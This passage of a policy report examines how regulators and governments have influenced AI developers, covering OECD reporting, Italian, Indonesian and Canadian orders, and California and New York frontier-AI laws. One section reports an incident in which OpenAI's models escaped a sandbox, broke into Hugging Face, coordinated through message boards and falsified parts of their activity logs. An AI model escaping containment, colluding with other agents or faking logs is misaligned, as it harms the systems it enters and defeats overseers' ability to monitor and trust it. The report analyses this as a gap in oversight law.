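The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises 20 of the reports. Many organisations attacked their own systems to find weaknesses. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that triggered extra safeguards when a model crossed them. Larger companies were trying out watermarks and similar marks for AI-generated content, but few organisations had adopted them. Organisations commonly cooperated with universities and governments, but their cooperation with civil society was less developed.

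Most of what frontier developers reported was already public. Anthropic, for instance, had published its capability thresholds in 2023. The reports are more useful for comparing practices, but comparison is difficult because the OECD let each organisation interpret "advanced AI" broadly. A company that trains frontier models and a small team that adapts someone else's model answered the same questions. Participants also objected strongly to any ranking, arguing that it would penalise honesty and deter others from filing. That may be true, but not ranking participants also protects companies with weak practices from comparison.

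Several participants said that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between engineers, lawyers and executives. Apart from the reports themselves, this is the clearest change in conduct anyone attributes to the scheme. The OECD does not name these participants, and a small company with a new AI policy probably had more to learn from the questions than OpenAI did.

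The reports also contain evidence of EU influence. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, notes that they emphasise EU legislation as a source for companies' AI governance. Japan started the process, but some companies used it to describe how they were preparing for European law.

The OECD released a second version of the questionnaire in May 2026. It has separate questions for model developers, application developers and companies that use AI, which should make the answers easier to compare. The OECD (2026) says more than 50 organisations have pledged to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere. Anthropic is not on the list, though it can file without a pledge. Pledging does not guarantee a report, as Amazon's first pledge shows.

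### A law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The Act sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires a national plan for AI. Companies must cooperate with government policy, but the Act contains no penalty for refusing. The government can study cases in which AI has violated people's rights, then advise the companies involved.

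Ministers wanted to encourage investment in a country where businesses and the public had been slow to use AI. They also argued that existing laws, such as those on crime, copyright and personal data, covered most harms. Companies in Japan can therefore still face penalties under those laws for what they do with AI, but not under this Act.

The Act also requires the government to write guidelines that fit international norms, which in practice include the Hiroshima code. Japan's 2024 guidelines for business had already reused the code's actions for developers of advanced systems, though the Japanese government had itself led the work on the code.

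An early test of the new Act came in October 2025, when users of OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 made clips with characters from Japanese animation. The government asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright, and the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, suggested that the government could use the Act if the company did not cooperate. But about a week before the request became public, OpenAI had announced that it would give rights holders more control over their characters, and American film studios were also complaining. Japan may have added to the pressure, but the episode is poor evidence that the Act gave it leverage.

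### Does voluntary work become law?

A fair objection to these instruments is that they bind nobody, so a developer can join only the schemes that help its reputation or sales. Salesforce, an American software company, presents the Hiroshima reports as a business advantage in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. A developer can also cite its report to argue that a law is unnecessary, although the OECD warns that taking part does not count as compliance with any other framework.

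A common argument is that legislators in a hurry use the text that is available. The OECD's definition of an AI system supports this. It began in a non-binding recommendation, and the EU and others later put it into law. The definition was short and ready when drafters needed it, and dozens of governments had already approved it.

IMDA's agent framework meets one of these conditions because it appeared early, when most AI laws contained little about agents. But no other government has endorsed it, and a legislator could hardly copy it whole, since it is more than 50 pages long and much of it is advice on what organisations could "consider". Individual recommendations would be easier to use, such as requiring human approval before an irreversible action or recording how often reviewers reject what an agent proposes.

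If a larger jurisdiction made those recommendations binding, its regulator would be enforcing rules whose content came from Singapore. That would be real influence for a country of six million people. Google, Microsoft and the other companies that advised IMDA would share that influence, because the law would reflect their preferences too.

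## Orders against single services in Italy, Indonesia, Malaysia and Canada

Governments without an AI law can still make demands of AI companies, because most countries already have laws on personal data, obscene material or online services. Several regulators have used these laws against individual chatbots. Companies have often answered the orders within weeks, whereas more than six months after South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect, only one foreign developer had registered a representative. But the changes companies made in response to the orders have been modest, and almost all were to the product built around a model, not the model itself.

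### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an emergency order that stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The order relied on the GDPR, which lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. According to the Garante (2024), its grounds included the leak, but also that ChatGPT gave false information about people and had no age check, although OpenAI offered it to anyone over 13. The Garante also found that OpenAI had not told people what it did with their data, or shown a legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models.

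OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy and told the Garante it was willing to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In April, the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met certain conditions by the end of the month, according to its notice *ChatGPT*. The company had to explain its use of data, choose a different legal basis for training, and let people correct or delete their data and object to its use, even if they had never used ChatGPT. It also had to ask Italian users their age.

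ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after OpenAI had published a fuller explanation and a form that let anyone in Europe object to training on their data. Returning Italian users had to confirm that they were 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. Three days earlier, OpenAI had given users worldwide a setting to keep their conversations out of training. Its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told Reuters that the setting came from months of work and had nothing to do with the ban. The age check is the change most clearly due to the ban, since only Italy had demanded it.

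The demand about training had the least effect. OpenAI switched from arguing that its contract with users justified the training to claiming a "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require consent. It is not known to have retrained a model or removed anything from one.

Much of Italy's leverage over OpenAI came from the rest of the EU market, where the same law applied. Within two weeks of Italy's ban, the Spanish authority had opened an inquiry and the EU's data protection board had set up a task force on ChatGPT. OpenAI's Italian revenue was too small to explain why it cooperated. The company later said that a €15 million fine was nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy in the relevant period, which puts those earnings at about €750,000.

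The Garante announced the fine in December 2024. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that the main grounds were training on personal data without an adequate legal basis and failing to inform people. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the fine was the only final decision of its kind in Europe.

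The court held that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI, PPC Land reports, but it did not clear the company of the violations. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company with offices in the EU answers mainly to the authority in the country where it has its main office. Rijo explains in *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds* that OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, which the court decided had ended the Garante's jurisdiction. The attempt to punish OpenAI failed after three years, whereas the emergency order had changed the product in a month.

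### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

The one-stop-shop rule protects only companies with an office in the EU, and DeepSeek had none when its R1 model became famous in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante gave DeepSeek 20 days to explain what personal data it collected, where it stored them and whether it trained models on them. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to immediately stop processing Italians' data.

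DeepSeek is not known to have changed anything to satisfy the Garante, but it agreed to a smaller request from Italy's competition authority. The authority opened a case in June 2025 because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its chatbot can invent facts, and closed it after DeepSeek promised more prominent warnings.

South Korea's privacy regulator negotiated with DeepSeek. The company appointed a Korean representative, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law, and on 15 February 2025 accepted the regulator's recommendation to suspend new downloads. People who already had the app could keep using it. The regulator then found that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The data included the text of users' prompts, which went to a company linked to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped sending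 the prompts and wrote a privacy policy for Korea that let users refuse some transfers. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

DeepSeek has not explained why it treated the privacy regulators so differently. One plausible reason is that a full answer to the Garante might have revealed training practices that broke EU law, while a new policy and an end to one data transfer were enough for the Korean regulator. Neither order affected R1 itself, since its weights were already public.

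### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to "undress" photographs of women and children, producing many of the sexualised images that Anneliese Dodds later raised in the British Parliament. Grok's developer, xAI, restricted image tools to paying subscribers on 8 January. Two days later Indonesia became the first country to block the chatbot, according to Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026).

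Indonesia acted under a 2020 ministerial regulation on online services. Indonesia Window's *Indonesian government suspends access to Grok App* reports that the ministry cited Article 9. According to ANTARA, the regulation gives the ministry broad authority to restrict platforms that fail to moderate prohibited content. The ministry summoned X and demanded concrete technical measures against further misuse.

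Malaysia's communications regulator first sent notices to X and xAI, on 3 and 8 January, citing a section of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 on offensive content, according to TechNode Global (2026). X's replies mainly described how users could report images. The regulator objected that this did not address risks from the tool's design, in a statement quoted by Bernama. Users can report an image only after someone has made it. Malaysia blocked Grok on 11 January but not the rest of X, the communications minister told Bernama (2026). The Philippines announced its own ban on 15 January, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school.

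On 14 January, X said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing for any user worldwide. X also said it would stop Grok from generating such pictures, but only in countries where they were illegal.

The blocks alone cannot explain the worldwide change. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, had opened an investigation two days before X's announcement, and California's attorney general opened one on the day of the announcement. What X did in each country is easier to attribute to the blocks. X's representatives met Malaysian officials on 21 January, and Malaysia restored access two days later, after X had confirmed that the required measures were in place (Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok*). The Philippines also lifted its block, ContentAsia reports.

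Indonesia kept its block on Grok longer. On 26 January its minister was still waiting for proof of compliance, according to Bernama's *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (2026). Indonesia began restoring access around 1 February, after X promised specific steps in writing (VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*). The ministry can review this decision at any time, according to RRI's *Indonesia's Government Closely Monitors Grok on Social Media* (2026).

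It is unclear how well the new safeguards worked. Malaysia's regulator did not say what they were (Daily Tribune, 2026). When Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested Grok in late January, it still produced sexualised images for most of their requests. A regulator that lifts a block because of a company's assurances needs a way to test them.

No larger jurisdiction blocked Grok. To block it, Ofcom would have needed a court order, which may be granted only if it is proportionate and would prevent significant harm. Ofcom noted that the law protects people in Britain and does not require platforms to restrict what people elsewhere can see. On 26 January, the European Commission opened a formal investigation under the EU's law on online platforms.

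The EU then used the Digital Omnibus to add a ban on "nudification" apps to the AI Act, which was not in the Commission's November 2025 proposal. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, almost 11 months after Indonesia's block. The timing suggests that the ban was a response to the scandal, but there is no evidence that European legislators were following Indonesia. In *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (Ang, 2026), experts said government action was probably inevitable because such images had become so easy to make.

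Indonesia also uses its power to block services to make companies register. The 2020 regulation requires online services to register with the ministry, and in July 2022 the ministry blocked PayPal, Yahoo and the games platform Steam until they did so. In January 2026 the minister said that most of the companies sent its 61 warning letters had since registered, including OpenAI, according to Bernama. Seven months later OpenAI had still not finished registering in South Korea, where that country's ministry had suspended fines.

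### OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Canada's ministers had no comparable power over chatbots because the country's AI bill had died in 2025. On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed eight people, including six children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over messages about violence. Its reviewers had considered telling the police but decided the messages did not show "credible and imminent planning".

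Evan Solomon, the AI minister, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa and said afterwards that they had offered no substantial new safety measures. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, said the government would regulate if the company did not change (Geist, 2026). Two days after the meeting, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy sent Solomon a letter of commitments (O'Leary, 2026).

In a video call with Sam Altman on 4 March, Solomon also asked OpenAI to apply its new criteria to accounts it had previously flagged, and to report on how it would identify dangerous users and those who return after a ban. Solomon said Altman had agreed. A spokesperson described the talks to BetaKit but did not confirm the review of old cases (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

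| Change | Role of Canada's government | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| More flexible criteria for telling the police | OpenAI says it made the change months earlier | Worldwide |
| Direct contact with Canadian police | Ministers asked for it | Canada |
| Review of accounts flagged in the past | Solomon asked for it; OpenAI did not publicly confirm it | Cases for Canadian police |
| Better detection of banned users who return | OpenAI promised it after the Ottawa meeting | No country limit stated |
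| Access to safety protocols for Canada's AI Safety Institute | Solomon said he would ask the institute to examine OpenAI's systems | Canada |

The change to the criteria matters most. OpenAI used to look for signs of a target, a means and a time, which a user planning violence might never mention to a chatbot. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the account to the police under the more flexible criteria. But she dated the revision to "several months ago", before the ministers had asked for anything, and outsiders cannot verify that date. In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described the same criteria as the company's general policy for ChatGPT. Canada's pressure may have led OpenAI only to publish the criteria, not to adopt them.

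The access given to Canada's AI Safety Institute is more unusual, because no Canadian statute had required OpenAI to show its "protocols" to anyone. Solomon later said the institute had seen all of them and was writing a report (Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*).

British Columbia's government (2026) said that OpenAI's leaders had yet to match their commitments with meaningful action for the people most affected. In September it sued the company in California, arguing that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). Victims' families had already sued, and OpenAI wants their cases moved to Canada because most of the witnesses and evidence are there, beyond the reach of a Californian court's orders (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). But a Californian judgment would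 be easier to enforce, since OpenAI has its headquarters in the state.

The federal government eventually proposed a law. Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would make companies disclose their criteria and procedures for notifying the police, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). Penalties could reach 3% of worldwide revenue, or 5% for offences (Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*). British Columbia had asked for a requirement that companies report violent conversations, but the bill does not include one (Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls*, 2026).

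Geist, a law professor, objects that such a requirement would be like making Google monitor people's emails and report on them. A company facing a fine for each missed threat would probably also send the police many harmless conversations. Disclosure avoids this, but it lets OpenAI choose its own threshold.

### Meta's withdrawal of news from Canada

Canada's Online News Act of June 2023 required the biggest platforms to pay news publishers whose work appeared on their services. Unlike the orders against chatbots, this was a new statute, written with Google and Meta in mind. Google negotiated a fixed payment of about C$100 million a year. Meta refused to pay, removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023, and had not restored it by early 2026.

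Meta could avoid paying anything by dropping news, which it said made up less than 3% of what people saw in their feeds. It kept its Canadian users and nearly all its advertising. The federal government stopped advertising on Facebook and Instagram, but those advertisements were worth only about C$11 million a year. As Geist points out, Canada's budget office had expected Meta to owe at least C$100 million, about nine times as much.

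Precedent probably mattered as well, since Canada had modelled its law on Australia's and other governments could have followed. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week, then restored it after the government softened the law. Canada acted later, when the company had already prepared its response.

Neither Meta nor the government has moved much since. Meta told a parliamentary committee that it would bring news back if Canada exempted it from paying, according to The Logic's *New federal government seems more open to changing the Online News Act*. In January 2026 the government said it did not intend to change or repeal the law (Osman and Patriquin, *Ottawa won't change Online News Act, despite U.S. objections*), though it was still open to a deal, Global News reported. The United States now lists the law as a trade irritant. Publishers do get money from Google,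 and a Government of Canada *Question Period Note* records a second annual payment of C$102 million. But an article in Policy Options (2026) criticises the replacement of reported news on Meta's platforms by short videos and influencers' commentary, and calls for the law to be repealed.

### Would this work for training or testing?

One thing the orders that worked had in common was that anyone could see the harm. Malaysian officials could tell what Grok was producing without access to xAI's computers. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its users might never notice, and a regulator would need expert testers to find out, preferably with the kind of access Britain's institute has. The regulator would also have to justify blocking a popular service over harm that had not happened.

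The remedies were also inexpensive. OpenAI added forms and an age check, DeepSeek rewrote a policy and ended a data transfer, and X restricted an image tool. None of them had to retrain a model. Meta, by contrast, faced a bill of at least C$100 million a year and stopped carrying news in Canada.

A government's threat to block one chatbot is credible partly because users can switch to another, as Indonesians who lost Grok could still use ChatGPT and Gemini. A rule on how models are trained would apply to every frontier developer, so if they all refused to comply, the government would have to block all the best models or back down. It could still block a single developer that refused after the others had complied, which is another reason to start with duties that most developers already meet.

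Acting together seems to help, but the evidence is limited. X restricted Grok worldwide when three countries had blocked it or were about to, and others were investigating. But Italy acted alone at first, and Canada's ministers got their police contact without help from other countries. These cases also made the news, and regulators have little reason to publicise letters that companies ignored.

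The closest example of an order about training comes from Brazil, whose data protection authority told Meta in July 2024 to stop using Brazilians' public posts to train AI or face a fine of R$50,000 a day. Meta suspended its generative AI tools in the country. The authority lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta had agreed to notify users, make it easier for them to object and leave out the data of people under 18. Brazil gained some control over whether its residents' data went into a model, but none over how Meta trained the model or which dangers it tested for. A company can leave out one country's data without changing anything else.

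Testing is a better prospect, provided that a government asks for evidence the developer already has. After an incident, it could block the service until the developer hands over the results of existing safety tests. If it wanted new tests before every release, it would have to demand them before any visible harm could justify a block.

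## California and New York: rules made where developers are based

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California. The state can summon their managers, protect employees who speak out and sue the companies in its own courts, which would be difficult for a government in Seoul or Brasília. But Congress can override California's decisions about AI. New York is in the same legal position, though the developers have branch offices there rather than headquarters.

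### What California requires

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, Senate Bill 1047, would have required developers to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths, pay for annual outside audits and keep a way to shut a model down. OpenAI opposed it, and eight of the state's members of Congress called the concerns behind it hypothetical, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed a narrower one by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener. That law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026.

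California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model above the same compute threshold that South Korea uses. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, decide whether to release a model, and protect its weights from theft. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model.

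A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control.

A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using its models internally. It must give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and no frontier developer may punish employees for warning the authorities about a catastrophic danger.

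California's law requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, in the words of an analysis by the state Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but it does not set a safety standard. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in about every 11 minutes at the revenue rate it gave in June.

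### How New York's law moved towards California's

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, but the act's final version follows the California law. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the act in December 2025, after legislators had agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

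| | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as amended in March 2026 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size test for the main duties | Computing costs | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Releasing a model with unreasonable catastrophic risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
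| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| Power to write detailed rules | No dedicated office | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Agencies can recommend changes to the legislature |
| Start | Replaced before it applied | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |

The most important provision RAISE lost was its ban on dangerous releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had favored the ban, which California lacked, because it gave the state recourse against a company that failed to protect the public. An early version of RAISE had also required outside audits and protected whistleblowers. Legislators dropped both, the audits after fierce opposition, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

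Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the fines fell by 90%. Hochul's stated reason does not explain the cut, since the original amounts were already specific. Pressure from industry is a more likely explanation. Hochul also signed the act eight days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, which made a shared position with California more attractive.

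New York gained a regulator in the new AI office of its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office can add detail to the act without another vote in the legislature, so New York's rules could become stricter than California's.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that closely mirrors SB 53. It also requires annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

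### Which duties were new

SB 53's preamble acknowledges that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The EU's Code of Practice covers many of the same topics. CSIS doubts that the overlap is a Brussels effect, because the same experts and companies worked on several of the texts at once. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code.

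| Duty in SB 53 | Developers' earlier practice | EU rules | What California added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Leading developers had published one | Signatories of the Code must have one | A penalty for breaking it |
| Publish risk summaries with each model | Common, in documents called system cards | Reports go mainly to the AI Office | Required contents, open to everyone |
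| Report serious incidents | Voluntary | Required since August 2025, for more kinds of harm | A report to the state, for fewer kinds of harm |
| Report on risks from internal use | Irregular | Tied mainly to models meant for the EU market | Regular summaries for the state |
| Protect whistleblowers | Companies' own policies | Protection for staff in Europe | Legal protection for staff in California |

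The last two rows show what a jurisdiction can gain from having developers based there. The European Commission can demand documents about a model on sale in Europe, but it can hardly protect an engineer in San Francisco from being fired.

Making a company's promises enforceable could also matter a great deal, but an early dispute showed how hard that is when the company writes the rules and can argue about what they mean. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. California has not announced any penalty.

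SB 53 may have had a more important effect that August, when OpenAI paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune. OpenAI said its unreleased Astra model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. Its framework already called for safeguards during development at that level, and SB 53 had made following the framework a legal duty. But OpenAI had reason enough to pause without the law, because its models had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier.

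The Future of Life Institute, a safety group, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 permits this and may encourage it, because a company cannot be fined for breaking a promise it has withdrawn.

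### The incident that fell outside the law

The Hugging Face break-in was the first big test of SB 53's reporting duty. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Under the law, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt.

The official's conclusion is open to question. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It exempts evaluations designed to elicit such deception, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Before the hearing, OpenAI staff had told a security conference that the agents worked together through message boards, according to Fortune. Later in August, outside investigators reported that the agents had also faked parts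 of their activity logs, which makes the case for a report much stronger.

OpenAI did report the break-in to the EU's AI Office. Being close to OpenAI did not help California because the state's legal definition was too narrow. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since opened an investigation, which he can do whether or not OpenAI had to file a report.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI was the first major developer to call for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The changes would have added little burden for OpenAI, which had already disclosed its own incident, while rivals that kept quiet would have had to start reporting.

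The legislative session ended ten days later. Newsom signed two bills that set up a state-recognised system for auditing AI, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), but the reporting gap remained. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing laws like SB 53, still listed better information on serious incidents among California's unfinished tasks.

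KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September Wiener and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws called on AI companies to agree to a safety pact. All three already had a law on the books, but they asked for voluntary action because none of those laws could make a developer slow down.

Outsiders cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported, because the law exempts the reports from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee responsible for the law, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

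### Washington's power to override the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject without setting its own rules. It considered doing this in 2025 with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the measure from a budget bill.

Trump then tried to achieve some of the same result without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold federal funds. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but these measures could make keeping one expensive. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, credits the order with narrowing or rolling back laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas, though Colorado's also faced strong opposition from local businesses.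 The order did not stop the laws in California, New York or Illinois.

Several federal bills would replace state rules with national ones. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a House draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, but Dunne points out that it would adopt much of the three states' approach. Developers would report on risks and incidents to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would license independent auditors.

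A Senate draft went further and would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). But at the end of September, leading AI executives met Trump and endorsed a plan that relied on the industry to regulate itself.

Anthropic had also been circulating a bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. It would let the government block a model only after showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not require outside evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. They also objected to its wording on state laws, which Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite, The Next Web reported that month. A broadly worded clause could remove New York's power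 to write new rules or Illinois's audits, even if the federal law contained nothing equivalent.

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, expects a national law in early 2027 at the earliest.

Federal preemption would stop states from enforcing their own rules, but they could still influence the national ones. OpenAI supports what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that Congress later turns into a national standard. If Congress copied the states' text, federal officials would enforce it across the country. State laws also give companies a reason to want a federal law, because one national rule is easier to follow than several state ones.

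### Could other countries use location in the same way?

Congress cannot override a South Korean or British law, so a middle power with similar influence over developers would have more secure rules than California does. But it is hard to say how much of California's influence comes from developers being based there rather than from the size of its market. The state's economy is worth about $4 trillion a year, roughly twice South Korea's, and New York's act applies even to models that companies develop elsewhere and deploy in the state.

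No leading frontier developer has its headquarters in Illinois, yet the state passed a stricter audit rule than California or New York, and OpenAI endorsed the law. If the developers submit to audits in 2028, where they are based will seem to matter less. But unlike a foreign country of 13 million people, Illinois is part of a national market that companies would find awkward to divide, and it can rely on other American courts to enforce its judgments.

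The best evidence that location matters comes from charity law. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, so the company could restructure in 2025 only if the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, did not object. KQED notes that the restructuring was tied to an agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI agreed to stay in California and to keep a safety committee with the power to halt a model's release. The committee already had that power, so the agreement mainly stopped OpenAI from removing it. Still, Delaware, with only about a million residents, obtained safety commitments that much larger countries could not have demanded.

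Few foreign governments have a frontier developer's parent company in their territory. They are more likely to host a subsidiary, a research office or a data centre.

A subsidiary gives local courts assets to seize and managers to question, but it can also help the company. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary helped it escape Italy's fine, and some companies may be able to cite their Korean subsidiaries to avoid appointing a representative. Sales office staff also know little about how engineers in San Francisco train a model.

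Research offices are more promising than sales offices. For example, British whistleblower protection could help Google DeepMind's staff in London disclose, without the company's consent, information that no sales office has. The same law would achieve less in a country where developers employ only salespeople.

A data centre could make leaving more expensive. In the earlier invented example, a developer left a country because complying with a training rule would have cost $70 million a year and its local profit was only $40 million. If it also ran a data centre there, and losing it would cost another $100 million a year, leaving would cost $140 million a year. If the regulator could shut the data centre as well as the service, the expected penalty for ignoring the rule would rise from $56 million to 80% of $170 million, or $136 million. Complying, at $70 million, would then be the cheapest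 option.

To work, a state's law must apply to computing as well as to local sales. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the law by ending sales in the state while keeping its data centre there. SB 1047 offers a partial model. CSIS notes that it would have required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were, a duty that EU legislators never seriously considered. Because Newsom vetoed the bill, nobody knows how developers would have responded.

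The host also has the least bargaining power when it first negotiates. The economist Raymond Vernon described in 1971 how foreign investors can demand good terms before they build a mine or factory, then lose bargaining power once they cannot move it. Data centres may follow the same pattern, but investors know this and can ask for guarantees in advance. Many developers also rent computing power from other companies, so they can move their work without moving a data centre. A host that changed its terms later could face a claim under an investment treaty and would probably struggle to attract the next project.

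No government is known to have used a data centre to make a frontier developer change how it trains or tests a model. OpenAI and its partners are building one of the largest sites outside the United States, in Abu Dhabi. The best-known conditions there came from the US government, which wanted security assurances before it allowed the export of American chips.

Developers also gain influence over the state that hosts them. California had more legal power over frontier developers than any foreign government when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York dropped its ban on dangerous releases before the ban took effect. CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed while those closer to industry practice became law. A middle power that competed for data centres with tax breaks and cheap electricity would face the same pressure from companies that could still build elsewhere.

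## Joint action by middle powers, and pressure on them from the United States

Few middle powers host a frontier developer's headquarters, and most have markets too small to justify an expensive change in how a company trains its models. They might have more influence as a group. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have about 310 million people, nearly as many as the United States, and a few middle powers make equipment needed to produce advanced AI chips. Researchers and campaigners have proposed several ways to combine these strengths. But the United States can put pressure on each country separately, and in June 2026 it showed that it can quickly cut all of them off from a model.

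### One set of conditions for several markets

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London foreign policy think tank Chatham House, offers four strategies. A country can specialise in one part of the AI supply chain and block foreign takeovers of important companies. It can align itself with the United States or China in return for written guarantees of access, as the United Arab Emirates has done with Washington. It can hedge by buying from several countries and insisting that their systems work together. Or it can share by building infrastructure with partners, adopting the same rules and bargaining with AI companies as a group.

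Aligning and hedging are ways to get AI on better terms. Sharing is more likely to change what a developer does, because a common rule is cheaper to obey and more expensive to ignore. In the earlier invented example, one country's testing duty cost a developer $16 million a year: $6 million for the tests and $10 million for the risk that five other governments would demand their own. If all six accepted the same $6 million test, that risk would disappear, and a refusal would endanger the developer's profit in six countries instead of one.

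The six governments would have to trust each other's testers. The joint tests that Singapore helped lead are a start, but they also showed how much scores depend on the testing method. No group of middle powers has yet made a shared test a condition of sale.

### Buying AI together

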